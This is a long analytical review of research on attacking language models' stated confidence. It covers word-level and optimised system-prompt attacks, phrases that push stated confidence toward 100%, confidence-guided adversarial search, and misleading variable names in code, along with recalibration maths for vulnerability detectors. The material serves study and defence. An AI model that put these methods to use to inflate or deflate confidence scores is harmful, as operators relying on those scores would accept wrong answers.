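Obadinma and Zhu asked models for their confidence in four ways. In the direct method, the model gives an answer and a percentage. In the step-by-step method, it writes out its reasoning first and gives both at the end. In the multi-step method, it scores each step of its reasoning as well as the final answer, and its confidence is the geometric mean of these scores, so one very low score lowers the result sharply. In the sampling method, the model answers three times with some randomness. The most common answer becomes the final answer, and the confidence is the average of the three scores.

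An attacker could alter the question, the system prompt (the standing instructions on how to answer and report confidence) or the worked example (a sample question with an answer and a score). Someone other than the person asking could do this, by corrupting questions in a database before another person submits them or by publishing an altered worked example that a developer copies. In a coding tool, the equivalent targets might be the code under review, a project's instruction files and the examples in its documentation.

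The attacker solves:

minimise C(x′) over x′, subject to sim(x, x′) > τ

x is the original text, x′ is the altered text, C is the confidence the model states in its response, sim measures how similar the texts are in meaning, and τ is the minimum similarity. Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, this one does not require the answer to stay the same. The search stops if the answer changes, and the study records both the change and the final score.

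Four of the attacks make small edits to one text. Two delete each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then edit the most influential words first, one with synonyms and the other mainly with misspellings. Of the other two, one makes random typos and the other randomly substitutes, swaps and deletes words. All four keep an edit only if it lowers the stated confidence and a separate model rates the new text as similar enough to the original. That rating only approximates similarity in meaning, so an edited question may occasionally have a different correct answer.

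The remaining attacks search for a single string that lowers confidence on many questions when the attacker adds it to the system prompt. A genetic search starts with a set of candidate strings, measures the average confidence with each, keeps those that lower it most, and creates new candidates by splicing them together and changing words at random. A variant uses GPT-4 to write and combine whole sentences, so the result reads more naturally. By the paper's formula, the word-level search takes tens of thousands of model calls, but the attacker can then reuse the string without searching again.

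### How far the scores fell

The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on three question sets: MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams; TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions; and StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of inference. Each test used 200 questions. The table shows results for edits to the question, averaged over both models and all three sets. Falls are in percentage points.

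| How the model gives its confidence | Average before the attack | Fall after synonym edits | Fall after substitutions, swaps and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| With a score for each step | 70% | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| As the average of three samples | 91% | 5.9 | 7.6 |

Across all four methods, the synonym attack lowered the confidence score on 29% of questions, and the attack with substitutions, swaps and deletions lowered it on 43%. When the score fell, it fell by about 18 points on average, enough to move an answer from 90% to 72% and below many plausible thresholds. Some of the fall in the sampling method may be due to chance, because its scores vary from run to run and the attack keeps low ones.

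Edits to the system prompt lowered confidence more than edits to the worked example or the question. With the direct and step-by-step methods, substitutions, swaps and deletions lowered average confidence by 11.2 points when made in the system prompt, 9.0 when made in the worked example and about 5 when made in the question. In the worst case, Llama-3-8B's average confidence on StrategyQA fell from 92.4% to 51.8%.

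Obadinma and Zhu also ran two of the question attacks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Stated confidence fell by an average of 4 to 7 points, and the attacks changed 13% to 27% of the originally correct answers. The larger models were therefore not clearly safer than the smaller ones.

The headline result, a fall of up to 30 points in average confidence with changes to 100% of correct answers, comes from the reusable strings. They were much less effective on average, as a comparison with randomly chosen words about confidence shows:

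| Text added to the system prompt | Fall, Llama-3-8B | Correct answers changed, Llama-3-8B | Fall, GPT-3.5 | Correct answers changed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45% | 0.8 | 6% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 | 56% | 1.6 | 7% |
| Optimised sentence | 3.4 | 7% | 6.7 | 7% |

On Llama-3-8B, random words changed nearly as many correct answers as optimised words did, so the optimisation mostly affected confidence. On GPT-3.5, the optimised words were barely more effective than the random ones.

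The maximum, a 29.5-point drop in average confidence, comes from Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning. The percentages reported for this setting fit multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the model originally answered only about 11 of the 200 questions correctly, while random guessing among four options would get about 50 right. Something other than the model's knowledge, such as the answer format or the way the software extracted answers, may have affected the result. Random words alone changed about nine of the 11 answers but lowered average confidence by only 1.3 points.

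The scoring rules may also have affected the results. When a response contained no readable answer or score, the software recorded "none of the above" or the confidence of a random guess (25% with four options). Obadinma and Zhu call such cases rare. But if a string disrupted the format of some responses, those failures would appear in the results as lower confidence, changed answers or both.

### When a lower score is the right response

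When an attack lowers a model's stated confidence, the drop is useful if the attack has also made the answer wrong, but misleading if the answer is still correct. Average confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases. Obadinma and Zhu found the largest changes in confidence on questions where the answer also changed. They also tested attacks that targeted only confidence, and concluded that the vulnerability doesn't depend strongly on whether the answer changes.

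When a question has only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, but a model can state a confidence below that. On StrategyQA, where every question has two possible answers, Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence with the direct method was 43.2% before any attack. Typos lowered it to 20.3%, while the confidence computed from the same model's token probabilities rose from 92.3% to 95.7%.

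A tool with access to both signals could detect such a gap, but it would also raise many false alarms. In most of the comparisons on Llama-3-8B, the two signals were weakly or negatively correlated even without an attack.

The study also used AdvGLUE, an existing benchmark of texts altered to make models misclassify them rather than to change their confidence. On its film reviews, Llama-3-8B's accuracy with the direct method fell from 61.8% to 42.0%, while its average confidence fell only from 74.0% to 71.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, and its confidence from 92.7% to 90.4%.

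Obadinma and Zhu interpret these small changes as robustness, but they are a failure for a tool that relies on the score. Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 12 points above its accuracy before the edits and 29 points above it afterwards. GPT-3.5's went from 7 points below its accuracy to 4 points above it. The edits targeted only accuracy, but they left both models overconfident.

Another test removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with those that had the most influence on the score. Answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence moved by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone. Stable confidence is desirable under harmless edits, but a useful estimate should fall when a model can no longer tell what the question is.

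### Raising the score by asking

All of the optimised attacks lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks that raise confidence are possible but have less room, because models already state high confidence. That limits how far the average can rise, but a tool with a 95% threshold would accept a wrong answer if an attack raised its stated confidence from 90% to 95%.

Their own tests show that plain phrases can easily raise the confidence score. They added 12 short statements or requests about confidence to the questions, such as asking for a high score or claiming a particular level of confidence. When the added text claimed 100% confidence, GPT-3.5's average score rose to between 97.4% and 100%, depending on the elicitation method. The multi-step method had the largest rise, from 69.1% to 97.4%. Between 7% and 20% of the originally correct answers changed.

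This is an overconfidence attack that needs no search. With the direct method, the average stated confidence rounded to 100.0%, so practically every answer had the same score. A tool that filters answers by confidence would then accept nearly all of them at any threshold, and the error rate among accepted answers would be close to the model's overall error rate.

The effect depended on the model and on where the phrase appeared. Llama-3-8B's average with the direct method rose by 11.6 points to 98.4%, but its multi-step score hardly changed. In the system prompt, the same phrase raised GPT-3.5's multi-step score by only 1.2 points. Small edits showed the reverse pattern, working better in the system prompt than in the question. A person could easily spot such a phrase in a short question but might overlook it in a long issue thread or a comment deep inside a source file.

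### Defences

Obadinma and Zhu tested defences that other researchers had designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. They used the sentence-like strings as the attacks because natural text is harder to filter. The numerical results below are for Llama-3-8B.

Paraphrasing has a model rewrite the prompt before the target model reads it, in the hope of breaking the attack. Here it often made confidence fall further. On MedMCQA with the direct method, the attack alone lowered average confidence by 0.9 points, but with paraphrasing the average ended up 34.5 points below its original level. On TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, the fall grew from 1.9 to 24.0 points. Paraphrasing also changed the stated confidence score on 34% to 92% of prompts without an attack.

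SmoothLLM randomly changes the prompt to disrupt any optimised text. It produced smaller swings in stated confidence, but it still changed the score on at least 71.5% of unattacked prompts and did little to consistently restore the original scores on attacked prompts. With SmoothLLM applied, average confidence on MedMCQA with step-by-step reasoning was 10.2 points below its original level for attacked prompts and 11.4 points below for unattacked prompts.

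The other two defences are meant to reject suspicious prompts. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and LLM-Guard scans for unsafe content. In most cases, both let through more than half of the prompts on which the attack had lowered confidence.

The small edits also lowered confidence when the models reported it in other ways. When Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 chose from seven phrases between "completely certain" and "very uncertain", the converted score fell by about 6 points on average. Obadinma and Zhu also asked for the score separately from the answer. In a second prompt, they showed the model its answer, without identifying it as the model's own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The edits lowered this score by an average of 8.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.8 for GPT-3.5.

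A stricter similarity requirement may help against some edits. When Obadinma and Zhu halved the minimum similarity, the typo attack on Llama-3-8B's MedMCQA answers caused an average fall of 13.7 points instead of about 5, but GPT-3.5's results hardly changed.

### A published score can guide an attack

An attacker can also use the stated score to help change the answer. Attackers of closed models often can't tell whether a failed edit to the input came close to working, because the model returns only its answer. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get this feedback by asking the model how sure it is.

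Their attack on text classifiers asks the model for several guesses at the right class, then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". It combines the guesses and levels into an approximate probability for each class. The attacker then replaces a word with a synonym and asks again. If the probability of the current answer falls, the attacker keeps the replacement and moves on to another word. This continues until the answer changes or the attacker runs out of options. Formento and colleagues point out that the attacker can then start to maximise confidence in the new, wrong answer.

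In reported tests of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on film reviews, news topics and StrategyQA, the attack succeeded more often than SSPAttack, the leading earlier method that uses only the model's answers. It also used fewer queries and stayed closer to the original text. The confidence scores only had to show, often enough, whether an edit had moved the model closer to a wrong answer, so they didn't have to be perfectly calibrated.

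A vulnerability detector could give an attacker the same help. Suppose it labels a submitted function "vulnerable" with 90% confidence, and the attacker then renames a variable. If the label stays the same but the displayed confidence falls to 80%, the attacker knows to keep the new name and try another edit. An attacker who saw only the label would learn little. Hiding the score from people who submit code would remove this feedback, unless they can query the same model themselves. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), the attacker asks the model to choose between altered inputs, so even a tool that never gives a numerical score may reveal which edits are promising.

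### When a user suggests the answer

People who submit code often say what they believe about it, for example that a patch fixes the bug. Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so such a statement might distort both the answer and the model's confidence in it. However, *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that uncertainty estimates tended to be more accurate, as measured by a lower Brier score, when a user suggested an answer.

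A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. An estimate that always equals the base rate p has a Brier score of p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% or only 10% are. A suggestion that pushes accuracy towards either extreme can therefore lower the score without improving that separation. The result also doesn't account for how confident the user claims to be, and Obadinma and Zhu's phrases show that such a claim can raise GPT-3.5's stated confidence to nearly 100%.

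A model can be right to change its confidence after a suggestion, since another person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) proposes separating the effect of evidence from deference by comparing the model's uncertainty when the prompt attributes a belief to nobody, to a third party and to the user. Any further change between the last two cases suggests that the model is deferring to the user. A similar test for code review could attribute the same claim about a patch to the patch's author in one prompt and to an unrelated developer in another.

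Training a model to agree with users may do little harm to calibration. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.006 compared with the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

### Newer research and the gap for code

Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o all date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size in current models. Later research has mostly examined why models state high confidence and which contexts affect it. Published work so far seems to include no optimised attack that raises verbal confidence, and no direct attack of any kind on verbal confidence in a coding task.

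Some later studies suggest weaknesses that such an attack might exploit. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examines whether added context inflates a model's confidence in its partly finished reasoning. When asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model typically chose 98 or 99. A tool would then have to set its threshold between two adjacent scores, and a one-point change could decide whether it accepts an answer.

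*URAG* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The prompt included the model's own earlier confidence scores, either unchanged or with the highest score swapped with a lower one, while the documents and answer options stayed the same. The paper compares the swapped version to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or misleading text in a model's input. One of the systems, REPLUG, was largely unaffected. Unchanged scores made little difference in most systems. For coding agents, the comparable risk is that a later agent reads a false score in a log or review comment.

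An attacker with access to the model's weights might also be able to raise the confidence it states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal components that inflate stated confidence, and reports that intervening on them improves calibration. In a test on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same under three other wordings of the confidence question. A malicious supplier might therefore be able to strengthen these components, and rewording the question might not remove the effect. The paper's interventions aim to improve calibration, so this attack still needs to be tested.

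Small samples also limit the evidence on more recent models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but tests each model on only 99 short-answer questions. It warns that a stated score may reflect a learned way of speaking instead of the model's internal uncertainty, and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains.

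In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, a coding agent put its chance of success at 72% before writing anything, and the estimate rose to 78% while another agent monitored the work. The agent justified the first estimate by saying that the issue was clear and the error message pointed directly to the problem, so a misleading but well-written issue might raise its confidence in the wrong fix. A direct test would give agents clear and vague versions of the same issue, some pointing to the real cause and some to a false one, and compare their stated confidence with the share of patches that work.

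## Misleading variable names and confident wrong answers

For code, the closest evidence comes from a test that was not designed to manipulate confidence. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave language models short programs with misleading variable and function names, asked what each program would output, and measured how confident the models were in their wrong answers. They calculated confidence from token probabilities, not from a number the model writes.

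### Meaningless names and misleading names

This Python function counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

For the list [4, 7, 10] it returns 2. A developer who wants to hide the function's purpose can replace the names with meaningless ones:

```python
def f1(v1):
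    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        if v3 % 2 == 0:
            v2 += 1
    return v2
```

An attacker might prefer names that describe some other function:

```python
def sum_odd(prices):
    total = 0
    for odd_price in prices:
        if odd_price % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

All three versions return 2. A reader has to trace the code when the names are meaningless, but can skip the tracing when they are misleading and answer 7, the sum of the odd numbers in the list. A model that has to guess should be uncertain, but one that relies on misleading names might assign high probability to every token of a wrong answer.

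On some tasks, models follow misleading names rather than the code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the names from an unrelated "donor" function. They asked models to choose between a description of what the code did and a description of the donor. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with the original names, 99.0% with placeholders such as `var0`, and 76.1% with the donor's names. Because placeholders did not lower accuracy, the loss came from the meaning of the donor's names. On another task, three models had to state the type of a variable when the surrounding code determined it. Renaming that variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

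Predicting a program's output falls somewhere between these tasks, because the code determines the answer but the reader has to work through the code to find it. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested four larger models on this task with two sets of programs. Accuracy was lower with misleading names than with placeholders in four of the eight comparisons and higher in the other four. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 82.9% with the original names, 75.5% with placeholders and 82.3% with misleading names.

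Original names can cause errors too. *When Names Disappear* changed the inputs to the LiveCodeBench programs, and with the original names Llama 4 Maverick still gave the output for the old input in nine cases, apparently from memory. With misleading names, it did so in three. Neither this study nor Shen and colleagues' measured confidence. An earlier study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared nonsense and misleading names on CodeBERT, an older code model, and did not measure confidence either.

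Variable names can be misleading even when no attacker chose them. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), a review of experiments with programmers, describes a study by Avidan and Feitelson in which some of the original developers' names were worse than the letters a, b and c.

### Accuracy on five versions of each program

Le and colleagues used five versions, or tiers, of each program: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with flattened control flow, and one with both flattened control flow and meaningless names. Flattening splits the code into small blocks and adds extra code, such as a loop with a state counter, to decide which block runs next. None of the changes affects the program's output, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched that output exactly.

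The accuracy comparison used 20 functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each version 25 times using 21 prompts, one of which the researchers repeated. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models and for the students who had already done the same tasks.

| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, meaningless names |
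|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason step by step, lost no accuracy when the names were meaningless but lost 12 points when they were misleading. Most of that loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%. With only ten functions in each language, a few could account for much of the difference. Of the three models not shown, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did slightly better with either kind of renaming than with the original names,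 and the other two never exceeded 6% accuracy.

### The students who did the same tasks

The functions and the students' results come from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 functions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. No student saw two versions of the same function.

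For the misleading versions, Nguyen and colleagues drew names at random from a large collection of real code, taking all the names for one function from the same subject area so that they would look plausible together. For example, they renamed `fibfib`, which computes a relative of the Fibonacci sequence, to `smoothArea`. Such names are unrelated to the function's purpose, but unlike `sum_odd`, they don't suggest a particular wrong output.

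Misleading names lowered the students' overall accuracy by only 2.4 points because a fall in JavaScript, from 43.3% to 26.2%, was largely offset by a rise in Python, from 37.5% to 50.0%. Meaningless names had a similar effect, with accuracy at 21.3% in JavaScript and 52.5% in Python, so the students' results provide little evidence that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones.

The most experienced students did best with misleading names, giving 15 correct answers out of 27 (55.6%), compared with 17 out of 42 (40.5%) with the original names. Le and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts rely on a program's structure rather than its names, and they found no model with the same pattern. But these "experts" were undergraduates who reported more than a year of experience, and the improvement could easily be chance, since the 95% intervals are 37% to 72% and 27% to 56%. Hänsch,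 Schankin and colleagues drew the tentative conclusion in the title of *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* from an experiment with 66 students.

At most tiers, the students' correct answers tended to be faster than their wrong ones. With misleading names, the correct answers were slower in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that quick readers trusted the names and answered "confidently but incorrectly". But they didn't ask the students how confident they were, so the study can't show whether people and models share this failure.

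### How the study defines a confident wrong answer

For the confidence analysis, Le and colleagues used a separate set of 50 programming tasks and nine models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each version of a task under five prompts, which gives 2,250 answers per tier. If a response has T tokens, its confidence is the mean of their log-probabilities:

c = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

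A score of −0.15, for example, corresponds to a typical token probability of about 86%. Le and colleagues then standardised the scores within each combination of model and condition:

z = (c − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

They call a wrong answer "high-confidence incorrect" if z is at least 1, meaning that its confidence is at least one standard deviation above the group's mean. The typical token probability needed to qualify therefore varies by group. It is about 86% in a group with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, but about 61% in a group with a mean of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

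Reasoning in this set ran to roughly 1,000 tokens per response, so a few low-probability tokens have especially little effect on the average. A model that reasons fluently towards a wrong number can get a high confidence score even if it assigns that number a low probability.

The disturbance can also be measured by the semantic distance between an old name and its replacement. An embedding model turns each name into a vector so that names with similar meanings lie close together. Le and colleagues add a term for how much more suggestive the new name is than the old one, then average over all the names in the program. A more distant name isn't necessarily more deceptive. Replacing `count` with `glacier` changes the meaning more than replacing it with `total`, but `glacier` gives no clue to the output, while `total` can lead to a wrong answer.

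The other measure, the identifier spike fraction, is the share of a response's uncertainty that is concentrated on names. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it. A token counts as a spike if its perplexity exceeds the response's median by more than three times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) or is among the highest 2% in the response.

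### Confident errors in the extreme cases

Le and colleagues compared four groups of answers at the extremes of these two measures. All the answers were about programs with misleading names. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Answers | Correct | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth on both measures (baseline) | 202 | 31.68% (64) | 4.95% (10) |
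| Highest fifth for semantic distance | 450 | 33.11% (149) | 6.89% (31) |
| Highest fifth for identifier spikes | 450 | 36.00% (162) | 8.44% (38) |
| Highest fifth on both measures | 80 | 21.25% (17) | 10.00% (8) |

Confident errors are twice as common in the last group as in the baseline, and accuracy is about 10 points lower. Le and colleagues conclude that misleading names trigger confident wrong answers only when a large semantic distance is combined with disruption around names.

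The doubling rests on 18 confident errors in total. For a proportion p among n answers, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of:

[p + k²/(2n) ± k · √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²))] / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

This gives intervals of 2.7% to 8.9% for the baseline and 5.2% to 18.5% for the extreme group. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so the interval for the difference itself is more useful. It runs from about −1 to +14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no increase and a large one.

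Even these intervals are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent, when answers for the same program tend to be right or wrong together. Each program has a single semantic distance, shared by its 45 answers from nine models under five prompts. The highest fifth for distance is therefore ten programs, and the 80 answers in the extreme group come from at most those ten. If the 80 answers were spread evenly over ten programs, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers for the same program, they would carry about as much information as 33 independent answers.

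The same problem affects the drop in accuracy, which Le and colleagues consider the clearest sign of a distinct kind of failure. Of the other 370 answers with many identifier spikes, 145 (39%) were correct, compared with 21% in the extreme group. Chance alone would rarely produce that gap if the answers were independent. But the two groups contain different programs, and the ten with the largest semantic distance may include some that are hard to trace under any names. Comparing each program with its own original version would separate the effect of the names from the difficulty of the program.

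Another comparison by Le and colleagues doesn't fit the claim that both disruptions are necessary. When they divided the answers into broader bands, confident errors rose from 1.52% to 5.94% between low and medium identifier spikes at low semantic distance, and from 3.99% to 8.79% at medium distance. At high distance, the rate barely changed, from 5.66% to 5.77%. Identifier spikes seem to accompany confident errors more consistently than semantic distance does, and they do so even without a large distance.

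Some confident errors may not be caused by misleading names. In the most confident tenth of answers, accuracy fell sharply for programs with both small and large semantic distances. Le and colleagues suspect that the models got stuck repeating the same text, which becomes more predictable with each repetition and ends up with a very high probability. An answer one standard deviation above the mean confidence is usually close to that top tenth, so repetition could account for several of the 18 errors. A tool could catch these cases by checking for repeated text.

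Below that level, distance seemed to matter. For programs with a small semantic distance, accuracy rose gradually with confidence through the middle of the range, from about 38% to 42%. For programs with a large distance, it peaked at about 55% in the third-lowest tenth of confidence, then fell to about 33% at higher confidence. In this group, a tool that raised its confidence threshold past that peak could have accepted a worse set of answers. However, neither group was consistently more accurate than the other, and the large-distance group contains a limited number of programs.

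The rate of confident errors is a share of all answers, so it doesn't determine accepted-set error, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a tool accepts only high-confidence answers, and 10 of 100 answers are confident and wrong. Accepted-set error is 20% if the tool accepts 50 answers and 67% if it accepts 15. Le and colleagues don't report how many correct answers in each group had high confidence, so readers can't calculate accepted-set error from their figures.

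### Wrong answers became more confident on some tasks and less on others

Le and colleagues also compared how confident models were in their wrong answers to the same task when the variable names were meaningless and when they were misleading. Averaged over the models, confidence was lower with misleading names on 26 of the 50 tasks and higher on 24. The changes ranged from −0.8 to +0.65 standard deviations. The table adds up the results for individual models, counting a task once for each model that had wrong answers to compare.

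| Type of model | Confidence fell | Confidence rose |
|---|---|---|
| Two code models | 51 | 26 |
| Four instruction-following models | 81 | 65 |
| Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 44 |
| SmolLM3-3B, another reasoning model | 25 | 11 |

The code models tended to become less confident in their wrong answers, which would help a tool that defers doubtful cases. The two distilled models, which learned from a larger model's reasoning, tended to become more confident. SmolLM3-3B became less confident, so reasoning training alone doesn't predict the direction. Individually, only two of the nine models differ from an even split by more than chance would usually produce, and both became less confident. They are Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose confidence fell in 21 of 28 tasks, and SmolLM3-3B. The evidence that misleading names make any particular type of model more confident is therefore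 weak.

Standardisation could also hide an effect that changes how a tool behaves. Suppose misleading names raise the confidence score of every answer by 0.05. If the researchers standardise the misleading versions separately, the group's mean also rises by 0.05, so every z-score stays the same and the effect disappears from the analysis. But a tool with a fixed threshold on the original score would accept more answers, including more wrong ones.

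Whether this happened depends on what "condition" means in the standardising step, and Le and colleagues don't define the term. If each tier was its own condition, the average z over all answers is zero in every tier by construction, and a near-even split between rises and falls is roughly what one would expect. If the prompt alone defined a condition, a shift between tiers would remain visible. The unstandardised scores would show whether this happened.

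### Larger models and deliberately chosen names

The models in this study are much smaller than those behind commercial coding tools, and larger models may be better at ignoring bad names. In *When Names Disappear*, misleading names lowered the accuracy of the four larger models by at most 9 points. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode wrong names in every test on readable code, although he ran each of these tests only once. Neither result shows how misleading names affect a large model's confidence in the answers it still gets wrong.

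The study may understate the risk from an attacker because it tested only one misleading version of each program and didn't select the names for their effect on confidence. An attacker can try many sets of names and keep the most effective one. If each set had an independent 5% chance of producing a confident wrong answer, about the baseline rate, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real chance probably varies widely between programs, and for some it may be close to zero.

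An adaptive test would generate many sets of names for each program, keep the sets that give the highest unstandardised confidence in a wrong answer, and compare them with the same number of meaningless renamings. Renaming attacks on vulnerability detectors already search candidate names, though usually to change the detector's label.

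## The confidence of vulnerability and defect detectors

A vulnerability detector reads a function and assigns a probability to each possible label, usually "vulnerable" and "safe". A defect predictor does the same with labels such as "wrong output" or "runtime error". Like image classifiers, both choose one label from a fixed list, and the probability of that label can serve as the confidence score.

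*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared 13 uncertainty signals on seven such models. It tested code only as it appears in the datasets, with no renaming or other alterations, and left adversarial changes to future work.

### Thirteen signals on undisturbed code

The vulnerability task uses Devign, a set of 27,318 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The defect task uses 33,822 C and C++ functions from CodeChef, a programming-contest site, with four labels: no defect, wrong output, timeout and runtime error. The models include CodeBERT and 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Rathnasuriya and Yang trained each model further on the task.

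Some of the signals, such as the highest label probability, the gap between the highest two, and the entropy, use only the label probabilities. Others measure disagreement between repeated runs with dropout or between the networks in an ensemble. To test how well a signal ranks predictions, the researchers rejected the least certain ones step by step and plotted the accuracy of the rest. The area under this accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the accuracy of the accepted predictions averaged over all levels of coverage. It equals 1 minus the average error on accepted predictions, which Galil and El-Yaniv used for images.

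| | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the seven models | 59.6% to 64.3% | 76.2% to 85.4% |
| ECE before recalibration | 1.79% to 48.65% | up to 72.13% |
| AUARC of many signals | 0.681 to 0.754 | 0.885 to 0.927 |
| AUARC expected from random ranking | 0.596 to 0.643 | 0.762 to 0.854 |

The last row follows from the first, because random rejection leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. Much of the difference in AUARC between the two tasks therefore comes from the models' accuracy rather than the quality of their uncertainty estimates. A perfect ranking would give an AUARC of a · (1 − ln a), where a is the model's accuracy. For CodeBERT on vulnerabilities, that is 0.92, while random ranking would give 0.63. Several signals reached about 0.75, roughly two-fifths of the way from random to perfect ranking.

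The largest ECE values must come mostly from underconfidence. Even if a model gave every prediction 100% confidence, its ECE would only equal its error rate. CodeBERT is wrong on 15.6% of the defect test set, so overconfidence can account for at most 15.6 points of its 72.13% ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The 72.13% is the ECE of mutual information, which measures disagreement between runs and isn't meant to be a probability of being right. CodeBERT's highest label probability, the most obvious confidence score, had an ECE of 9.7% on defects and 14.6% on vulnerabilities.

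With only two labels, several of the 13 signals rank the functions in the same order. If the more likely label has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p. The gap between them is 2p − 1, their ratio is p / (1 − p), and the entropy falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1. A tool with a given coverage would therefore accept the same predictions whichever of these signals it used. An attacker who raises p makes all of them indicate higher confidence, so checking one against another gives no protection. Signals based on disagreement between networks can carry separate information, although an attack on p may change them too.

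Rathnasuriya and Yang also report Brier scores, but the captions of the two tables appear to be swapped. The values labelled as defect prediction match the ranges that the text gives for vulnerability detection, and vice versa. The models' accuracy also suggests a swap. A constant estimate equal to CodeBERT's accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.232 on vulnerabilities and 0.132 on defects, close to the recalibrated scores if the captions are swapped.

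With that correction, CodeBERT's highest label probability had a Brier score of 0.244 on vulnerabilities, slightly worse than the constant estimate. The best recalibration lowered it to 0.217, a skill score of about 0.06. On defects, recalibration raised the skill score from 0.05 to 0.14. Even after the best recalibration, an operator learns little more about an individual function from CodeBERT's probability than from its overall accuracy, especially for vulnerabilities.

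### Why recalibration can't undo an attack on the ranking

Besides Platt scaling, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested two other ways to recalibrate the scores on held-out data. Temperature scaling, in their version, divides the score by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually reduced ECE sharply. On vulnerabilities, Platt scaling often brought it to 0.4–8.6%, and isotonic regression often to 0.9–4.2%. Temperature scaling was less reliable and raised the ECE of CodeBERT's highest label probability from 14.6% to 20.3%. The three methods did little to improve selective prediction. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of CodeBERT's entropy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but AUARC stayed at about 0.754.

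The reason is mathematical. Let sᵢ and sⱼ be the confidence scores of two predictions, and let f be a strictly increasing recalibration curve. Then:

sᵢ > sⱼ if and only if f(sᵢ) > f(sⱼ)

A tool with 40% coverage accepts the 40% of predictions with the highest scores. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function f leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the tool accepts the same predictions and the accepted-set error stays the same. This holds at every level of coverage, so AUARC can't change either. Temperature scaling with a positive constant and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing.

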